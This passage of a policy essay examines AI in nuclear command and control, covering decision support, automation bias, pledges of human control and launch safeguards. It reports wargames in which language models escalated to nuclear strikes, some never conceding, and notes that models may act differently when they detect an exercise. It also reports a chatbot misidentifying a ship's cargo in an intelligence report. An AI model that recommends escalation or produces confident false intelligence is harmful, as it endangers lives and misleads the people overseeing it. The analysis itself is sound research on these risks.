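Medvedev's post lacked nearly everything that made the threat in the surveys strong. He set no trigger condition, did not claim that anyone had switched Perimeter on, and joked that it might not exist. The post was much closer to the vague warning that MPs read first. The episode still shows that a politician can invoke an automatic system without harming himself. The target answered with a public show of force, though Medvedev had made no specific demand that the target could have met.

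### Answering an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz advise nuclear-armed states to strengthen their second-strike capabilities, since a country that doesn't fear decapitation has less reason to automate. This addresses the defensive motive, which was Lowther and McGiffin's, but does much less about coercion, because Russia in the Estonian scenario could use an automated threat no matter how well its missiles would survive an attack.

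For that case they suggest threatening sanctions against any country caught building such a system, and rehearsing NATO's response in war games. They also favour a treaty against automated launches. In the earlier draft they proposed that threatened governments announce in advance that they would not give in. This might discourage an aggressor who hasn't yet switched his system on. If he already has, both sides are now committed, like Schelling's engine driver and the strikers chained to the rails.

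NATO might also try to avoid the trigger condition. A computer that fires when it detects missiles or strike aircraft would not react to ground troops or artillery. Putin would have to decide himself whether to respond to those, so his threat to do so would be no more believable than an ordinary one. But the public may not make this distinction. In the first survey, explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, also reduced support for helping Estonia by military means Putin had not mentioned.

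## AI in warning, advice and simulated crises

A computer can largely determine what happens in a crisis even if nobody has authorised it to act. Software may choose which reports an officer sees, label one of them a threat and rank the possible responses. The officer then has a few minutes to agree or disagree. He keeps formal authority, but most of his information comes from the system he is supposed to check.

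### How advice becomes a decision

Armed forces use the term "decision support" for software that sorts information, assesses threats or recommends actions to a person who formally decides. Sorting may be the most powerful of these functions, because people can't question a report they never see. Suppose sensors and spies produce 10,000 reports a day, and an officer has time to read only the 100 that software picks. If the one report that would expose a false alarm is among the other 9,900, the officer could read all 100 carefully and still believe the alarm.

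A label can influence a decision nearly as much. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 could have held their fire, but their screen showed the aircraft as a missile. The list of options matters too, because a president who hears three options in four minutes is unlikely to think of another. Human staffs have always influenced leaders this way, but a president usually knows his advisers and can ask whether any of them disagreed.

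How much a person's approval adds depends on how often that person rejects bad advice. Suppose software gives wrong advice in 1 per cent of cases, and the officer who must approve it accepts 90 per cent of the wrong advice. Mistakes then get through in 0.9 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent if the software acted alone. The officer, who bears the whole responsibility, prevents one mistake in ten.

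Better software can reduce the total number of mistakes even if it makes people careless. If the software were wrong in 1 case in 500, and the officer relaxed so much that he accepted 98 per cent of the bad advice, mistakes would get through in about 0.2 per cent of cases. That trade-off is worthwhile for a routine task, where people can count the errors. With nuclear warnings there is no such count to show whether the officer's trust is justified.

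### Systems in use and systems planned

Armed forces already use AI decision support in conventional war. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help find targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that an Army corps using Maven with 20 people matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Ukraine uses several systems to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza and search databases of suspected fighters.

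Accounts of Lavender conflict. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system, although it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the results reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, commanders made the important decision in advance, when they set that level, much as a ship's captain does when he writes the settings for Aegis.

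The public evidence on AI in nuclear command and control is thinner, and most of it concerns plans. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton's March 2025 statement to the Senate as commander of US Strategic Command. Cotton wrote that the command "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", that it needed data scientists with the right expertise, and that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems. The statement describes intentions and doesn't show that AI already assesses missile warnings. The evidence from other countries, such as the Chinese papers on merging sensor data and the unconfirmed claim about AI in Perimeter, is no stronger.

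AI may also influence nuclear decisions indirectly, through conventional military systems. According to Hays, the modernised nuclear network has to fit in with a wider Pentagon project to connect the sensors and commanders of all its forces. The Pentagon is moving quickly to put AI into its conventional forces. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI strategy that covers everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. A president who receives a nuclear warning will want to know what the enemy's other forces are doing, and that information may come from AI even if the warning system contains none.

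### Who gets the minutes saved

AI could give leaders more time to decide by shortening the steps before the decision. Suppose a president who waits for radar to confirm an attack has nine minutes in all, and the assessment, conference call and briefing take five. If software cut those steps to two minutes, he would have seven minutes to decide instead of four.

Software could also improve the assessment. During the false alarms of June 1980, a simple program could have checked the American duty officer's display against the satellite data in less than a second.

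But somebody has to leave the saved minutes to the person deciding, and the war with Iran suggests that armed forces may prefer to spend them on doing more. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that American forces, with Maven's help, struck 1,000 targets on the first day. If 20 people had to check that many in a day, working 12 hours each, they could give each target about 14 minutes of one person's time. (Planners had presumably prepared many of the targets earlier, so the real checks may have been longer.)

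One of the strikes hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The likely cause was outdated data in the system, but it remains unclear how far Maven was responsible. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This is a sensible fix, although it relies on the software to check its own work.

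A commander selecting targets can choose to slow down, but in a nuclear crisis the pace also depends on the enemy. If each side believes the other's software lets it detect, decide and fire sooner, each has a reason to shorten its own procedures. The spiral Schelling described can then start even if the missiles haven't changed.

The most promising use is software that can flag a possible false alarm but can't raise an alarm itself. It would look for disagreements between sensors, signs of a fault, or a pattern that makes no military sense, and show them to the officer. If it wrongly flagged a real alarm, the country would lose some time, which matters little if its forces can survive an attack. A mistake by software that declares attacks would be much more dangerous.

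### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) disclosed that this was false.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's story. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

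The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation. Keating writes that nobody outside knows how the error came to light. A required check may have caught it, though very late, or the United States may have been lucky that one officer was suspicious.

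The story rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which may be too strong, since China could have responded to a boarding with only a protest. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Schuler attributes it to the chatbot. The chatbot produced the claim, and the analyst passed it on.

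Nobody had given the chatbot any authority. The analyst, the people who read his report and the commanders who sent the aircraft could all have stopped the operation, but each seems to have relied on the step before. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers would have had some doubt about a chatbot's answer on a screen, but in the usual format it looked like the work of people who had checked it.

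Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, found the story easy to believe. She told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question their data or report how uncertain it was. With AI, she said, it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from.

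The officials caught the mistake because preparing to board a ship takes time and they could still read the original intelligence. An officer with a missile warning may have neither the time nor the original intelligence. Some precautions would take little effort, such as marking every statement that came from AI, attaching the evidence for it, and having a second person read the manifest before any aircraft takes off. According to CNN, different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

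### Cadets and civilians

Keating calls the ship incident a textbook example of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are especially prone to it. In May 2025, they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

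Everyone had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten harder ones, with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, people gave an answer, received advice and could then change their minds. The adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers chose at random which adviser people got and whether the advice was right.

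The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases and the civilians in 11.6 per cent. The article's summary tables give higher figures, 14 and 23 per cent, but in about the same ratio. Cadets followed a well-tested adviser nearly twice as often as one still in testing, 8.5 per cent against 4.6. The adviser's testing status made almost no difference to the civilians. Neither group treated the AI adviser very differently from the human one.

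Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice. They used only the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. The civilians followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of these trials. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better-calibrated trust in the AI, perhaps because of their training.

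Skill could explain part of the difference. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. The civilians also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, though the researchers argue that this matters little for a task about the shapes of aircraft. The cadets were identifying pictures for a small course bonus, so the results may not show how officers would act in a war.

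The more useful result is that the cadets paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. People should do this, but it only helps if the description of the testing is accurate. An analyst who asks a general chatbot an unusual question may have no idea how reliable it is on that subject.

Training people to distrust machines would cause the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion. The crew of the *Vincennes* had correct data from Aegis in 1988 and still shot down an airliner. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people make more automation errors with a system that is always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Armed forces could plant known errors in exercises so that operators stay used to finding them. They should run these exercises on a separate computer, because a simulated attack reached the live American warning screens in 1979.

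### Language models as national leaders

Some researchers have let language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the decisions in simulated crises instead of people. They want to learn how the models reason, because officials may ask the models for advice. Nobody in this field proposes letting them make the decisions in a real crisis.

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let AI models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, objects that such studies typically used single decisions or simplified payoffs, which leave no room for reputation or learning.

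In his own simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The players led two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that had escalated further gained territory, with larger gains for a wider gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Once a side took a nuclear step, even a verbal one, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an "accident" would replace its action with a more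 extreme one. The rival saw the action but not that it was an accident.

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline between turn 12 and turn 20, when the side with more territory won.

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on cities or went further. The 95 per cent figure may be somewhat too high, because it appears to include every action ranked above limited nuclear use, and some of those were threats rather than strikes.

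The percentages below are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. The wins are against other models only.

| Model in Payne's games | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Strategic threat or beyond | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
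| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred the other side, which de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn. In the other two cases, according to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. Some of his footnotes, however, describe these two cases as deliberate choices.

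GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. It went as far as tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline, and at least that far in all eight with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, predicted that a conventional attack would come next. GPT-5.2 then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into all-out war.

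### What the deadlines tested

Payne suggests that training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. As he acknowledges, his games can't fully establish this, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in their wording. One stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another stated that "all options must be considered". A model that used nuclear weapons in these scenarios may have been responding to the wording rather than to the prospect of defeat.

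The fairest test of the deadline's effect is a contest over mineral deposits with a limit of 15 turns, because its briefing doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher in both of its games in this scenario. So either the deadline or the winner-take-all prize seems to have mattered.

These deadlines also differed from limits on decision time, because they were set in turns, and the rules did not give a model less time to reason on the last turn than on the first. They did create a final round. A player about to lose in that round has good reason to try something desperate, because nobody can punish him later, whereas a president would still have to deal with the consequences.

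The scoring also encouraged escalation. Escalating won territory, and nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but no model lost points for dead civilians. A threat to destroy cities counted in full only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models another reason to use one. A side could win with an all-out nuclear attack if the other didn't launch one on the same turn. Payne hid the numerical values of the actions from the models, but they could see the territory change after each turn.

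The scoring doesn't explain everything. GPT-5.2 played under the same basic rules without a deadline and mostly held back, even while it was losing.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with no opponent and no score. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. In each escalation scenario, the model advised a nuclear-armed country and could recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

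The researchers varied the country and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

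The benchmark tests one kind of pressure, though apparently not deadlines. In some versions, the models were told that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no clear effect on the other five. Changing the country had a larger effect. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference isn't necessarily prejudice, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

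The models often gave different answers to the same prompt, which an adviser who asked only once could not know. A model's five answers to an escalation prompt were all the same only 43 per cent of the time, with rates from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### Why the results differ so much

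GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. In the benchmark, it almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but in the other experiment, by Payne's count, it used them or escalated further in 9 of its 14 appearances.

Repetition explains some of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If a model chose nuclear use in 1 per cent of decisions, and each decision were independent, about 27 per cent of games would include nuclear use. That is far below 95 per cent, so most of the difference must come from the rules, the wording and how each side reacted to the other.

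The models may also have responded to signs that the crises were fictional. Payne's prompts referred to State Alpha, Premier Beta and numbered turns, and the benchmark used multiple-choice questions. A model that detects an exercise might escalate freely because nobody will die, or show restraint because its answers are likely to be judged. Neither experiment can separate these effects from what a model would recommend in a crisis it treated as real.

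Neither experiment had human players, which makes the results harder to interpret. Payne calls the models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards, and no leader has used one in a crisis since 1945. But people playing for territory in a game that rewarded escalation, as those leaders were not, would probably use nuclear weapons fairly often too. The 2024 comparison with experts can't show whether they would, because according to Jensen and colleagues that game had no nuclear options. Researchers could ask military officers to play Payne's game under his rules, and then have both officers and models play a version that heavily penalises nuclear use.

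Until somebody does this, the games are poor evidence that AI is more warlike than people. They are better evidence that a model's restraint in one setting may not carry over to another. This is a serious problem for pre-delegation, because whoever delegates needs to know how the system will behave. A ship's gun should respond the same way each time it receives the same radar track with the same settings, but a language model given the same situation twice may recommend waiting the first time and a nuclear threat the second.

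Engineers can make a model give the same answer each time by turning down a setting that adds randomness, which the benchmark left fairly high. This would hide the problem more than solve it, because a small change in wording might still reverse a close decision. For advice, it would be better to ask the same question many times and show the commander all the answers. If 12 of 20 recommended waiting and 8 recommended a nuclear threat, he would at least know not to rely on any single answer.

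## Promises to keep people in control of nuclear launch

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promises have some value, but none is a treaty. A government could keep its promise and still rely on launch on warning, advance permission to commanders, or AI advice.

### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France were the first to promise to keep people in control of nuclear launch. They did so in a joint working paper submitted in August 2022 to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, they committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing" and executing decisions on nuclear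 use. The paper is a political statement with no legal force.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, said that Washington would welcome a matching statement from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. That September, at a conference in Seoul on military AI, 60 countries signed a statement affirming human control where AI is used in nuclear command. The United States, Britain and France were the only permanent members of the UN Security Council to sign, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI.

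China made its own promise on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the 2022 wording. RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, points out that it covers the decision itself but not the use of AI inside command systems. It was also only a statement by two leaders, and Biden left office nine weeks later.

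Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI only in general terms when they met in October 2025. In May 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that there had been no further talks and urged Trump to reaffirm the promise and leave the details to experts. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two leaders met in Beijing later that month and agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Sun, a researcher at Tsinghua University, expects little openness about nuclear systems soon. In November 2026, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still left it to future agreements to turn the promise, a "broad political principle", into working safeguards.

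American law goes slightly further than the Biden–Xi statement. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The defence authorisation act for 2025 instead contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This covers the role of the people who execute an order, which the Biden–Xi statement doesn't mention, but it sets no penalty and doesn't restrict funding. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2025) argued that a firm legal requirement for human oversight was essential but not sufficient.

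### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico brought the subject to the UN General Assembly with its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems, with or without AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution isn't legally binding, and Mexico stressed that it created no new process and cost nothing.

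The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

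Three of the opponents had therefore rejected a text whose preamble took note of their own promises. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. The text indeed mentions benefits only for disarmament and its verification. Some sympathetic governments agreed with the objection. Australia voted yes but wanted more balance, and Japan abstained over the same concern. The American vote may also reflect a wider change of policy. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that the United States also opposed a more general resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024.

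Russia called the resolution premature. Its delegate argued in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to "varied interpretations". He also said that nuclear states should be the main participants in such discussions. But an existing forum under the five recognised nuclear powers, including Russia, did not cover AI as of early 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. His point about definitions is a good one. Switzerland, which voted yes, complained that the text ignored what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Still, agreeing on definitions isn't hopeless, since Chinese and American experts in an unofficial dialogue have already issued three reports on AI terminology.

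India gave the clearest statement of any abstaining country. Its delegate said at the United Nations (*First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025) that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve command systems and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. China gave reasons similar to those of the Western powers. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences in how nuclear states run their systems and how much they disclose.

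North Korea's position is the most worrying. A law it passed in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. Outsiders can't tell whether "automatically" means that a machine would launch the strike or only that officers have standing orders to fire, which would be pre-delegation to people.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for the session that began in September 2026.

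### What the promises allow

A president who launches on warning has made a human decision, even if he had four minutes and the alarm was false. A commander who launches under authority that a president gave him years earlier has also made one. Eisenhower's instructions, which gave commanders this authority in advance, would therefore have satisfied the Biden–Xi wording.

The table applies the two main promises to arrangements from earlier cases, including some in countries that never made the promises.

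| Arrangement | 2024 wording: "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 2022 wording: also actions "critical to informing" it |
|---|---|---|
| President launches on warning | Allowed | Allowed if people control the warning process |
| Commander uses advance permission | Allowed | Allowed |
| President approves a response that AI recommends | Allowed | Unclear |
| Perimeter, if an officer in the bunker decides | Allowed | Probably allowed |
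| Perimeter, if sensors trigger the launch | Banned, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Banned, with the same doubt |

It is unclear how the 2022 wording applies to AI advice. An assessment of incoming missiles is surely "critical to informing" a president, but nobody has defined how involved a person must be in making it. An officer who reads the software's conclusion and passes it on is involved, even if he adds nothing. This ambiguity matters more as the use of AI spreads. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission, particularly for interpreting large amounts of data. That doesn't establish that AI assesses missile warnings, but the Biden–Xi promise would permit it to.

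The last row shows the biggest gap. Under the American dead hand proposal of 2019, the president would have made his choices before any attack. A government with such a system could claim, with some truth, that a human had made the decision, even though that person might have made it three years before the attack and without knowing anything about it. To close the gap, governments would have to promise that a person who is free to refuse will give the order after the warning arrives. None of the main texts includes that condition.

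A promise that covers only AI could miss an automatic launch system. Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" for systems trained on large datasets, not those that follow preset rules. A trigger that fires when light, radiation and pressure sensors all agree needs only preset rules. The UN resolution avoids this problem by covering every nuclear command system.

Most leaders give up little by promising to keep people in control of nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that voters would punish an elected leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to delegate such decisions. This is convincing for leaders who expect to survive the first hour of a war, but one who expects to die in that hour will lose control anyway, and may prefer to leave the decision to a machine rather than to an officer he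 distrusts.

### Checking a rival's software

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may be unable to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a setting that lets software send the launch order. Inspectors at the command post could check the setting, but an engineer could change it after they left.

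Reading the launch system's code wouldn't verify a promise to keep people in control, for the same reasons that publishing code wouldn't prove an automated threat is real. The human part is even harder to inspect, because a visitor can confirm that an officer sits at a desk with a key but not that he would ever refuse to turn it. The best evidence would be records of exercises in which officers received false alarms and rejected them, but no nuclear power is likely to share those.

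How easily a violation would come to light depends on why the government automated. A government that wants to frighten others has to tell them about the system, so it would break the promise openly. But one that fears a strike on its leadership could keep its system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, and only a spy or a defector might reveal it.

Governments can still make cheating less attractive. They can publish their procedures, as the UN resolution asks, and tell rivals about false alarms afterwards. A public promise may also help officials inside the government. An engineer told to remove the officer from the launch sequence can cite the promise when he objects.

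### Safeguards for the machinery

Safeguards that a country adopts for its own protection don't depend on verification. The broadest is a fail-safe review, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check on the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. Such a review can find faults that would otherwise go unnoticed until an alarm sounds. For example, outside reviewers might well have objected to the format of NORAD's test messages before it contributed to the false alarms of 1980.

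A review takes no time away from a crisis, but it costs money, exposes secrets to more people, and achieves nothing if the government ignores the findings. AI also makes reviews harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that past reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that testers could validate them. It also notes that few people understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations. If engineers updated a model every month, a review every two years would examine one version in 24. It is safer to freeze the software between reviews or to make each update pass a smaller review.

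Another safeguard is a list of functions that AI may and may not perform. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He proposes that China and the United States divide nuclear systems and crises into separate steps, assess the risk at each one and agree on limits. A sensible list might allow AI to look for signs of a false alarm and schedule maintenance, but not to declare an attack or rank the president's options. This would address automation bias and the gradual process by which advice becomes a decision.

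Such a promise would give up whatever time AI could have saved at the forbidden steps, perhaps a few minutes of the president's half hour. Some supporters of AI in this field would accept that. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, as saying that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. A harder problem is that AI can influence nuclear decisions indirectly, through conventional intelligence and targeting, so the list of forbidden steps would need to cover the information used as well as the equipment.

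Requiring independent confirmation guards against false alarms from one faulty sensor. For the United States, waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning roughly halves the time left for assessment and decision. No other measure here takes up as much time, unless a country goes further and waits for an explosion. Independent confirmation is probably also the most valuable measure, provided that the sensors really are separate. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, the confirmation may not be independent, despite the delay.

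### Safeguards for the order

Subordinates sometimes refuse orders, which has also given militaries an informal safeguard. Most Soviet command centres, for example, refused a mistaken alert order in the 1970s. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that automation removes this protection, because a machine that always obeys will pass a corrupted order straight to the weapons. In the extreme case, a single hacker, plotter or faulty system at the top could take over most of a country's forces. He is mainly concerned with future armies of autonomous weapons, and suggests protecting them with methods that nuclear states already use.

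One safeguard is authentication. The sender adds a code to the order that only someone with a secret key can produce, and the receiver checks it before acting. If anyone forges or alters the order, the check fails. A computer can do the check in well under a second, and people can do it in a few minutes. Authentication stops impostors, but a genuine order based on a false alarm still passes. If the software holds the key, every order it sends will also pass, so engineers should keep the key where only a person can use it.

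Requiring more than one person to authorise a launch guards against a leader who is mistaken, unstable or acting alone. Russia reportedly has such a rule, and the United States does not. But finding and briefing a second person takes time, and the rule makes it more likely that nobody can give the order. Suppose each of three leaders has an 80 per cent chance of being alive and reachable in time. If any one of them can authorise a launch, the country can respond 99 per cent of the time. If two must agree, this falls to about 90 per cent, and if all three must, to 51 per cent.

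Requiring a second person to approve a launch protects against error only if that person thinks independently. If each of two people would approve a launch in one of every ten false alarms, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve in one of every hundred. If both are reading the same AI summary, the figure could be close to one in ten. The second person should therefore see the raw sensor data or hear from different advisers.

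Torges expects commanders to welcome authentication, which protects their control, and to resist a requirement for a second signature, which limits it. Presidents usually have to agree to any such limit on their own control.

The remaining safeguard is to limit how much force any one command post, or node, can direct. If eight nodes each control 50 missiles, an intruder who captures one can fire 50 instead of 400. This takes little extra time if all eight receive their orders at once, although a real order is more likely to fail to reach some of them. It works only if the nodes don't share a weakness, such as identical software. The benefit is also limited for nuclear weapons, because 50 missiles would still cause a catastrophe and probably a full-scale reply, so the measure makes more sense for drones. Perimeter's designers did the opposite and gave one bunker a way to send orders to the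 whole surviving missile force.

### If a rival ignores the rules

A country that adopts all these safeguards will respond more slowly than one that doesn't. Critics can reasonably ask why it should accept the delay when it can't check what its rival is doing. Torges himself thinks that once one side automates its forces, the other may feel it has to do the same.

The objection that human control is too slow is strong for conventional forces, because a faster drone swarm may win, but much weaker for nuclear retaliation. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, including 500 on submarines that its enemy can't find, and needs 200 to deter an attack. If it waits and loses every warhead on land, it still has two and a half times as many as it needs. Deciding in one second instead of ten minutes wouldn't help a rival sink more submarines. The slower country does lose some chance of destroying enemy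 missiles before launch, which matters to planners who want to limit the damage from an attack.

A country that copied its rival's automatic system would still be in danger from the rival's. If the rival's system would launch by mistake once in 1,000 years on average, and the copy is no better, one or the other would launch by mistake about once in 500 years. The country would do better to spend the money on communications that still work after an attack and on a clear line of succession.

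This reply doesn't work for every nuclear state. A country with a few dozen missiles in known places, and a hostile neighbour a few minutes' flight away, may lose its whole force if it waits. Even a large power might become nervous if AI seemed likely to expose its submarines. Such countries have the strongest reasons to break a promise about human control, and mobile missiles or a protected reserve command post would do more to help them keep it than another declaration.
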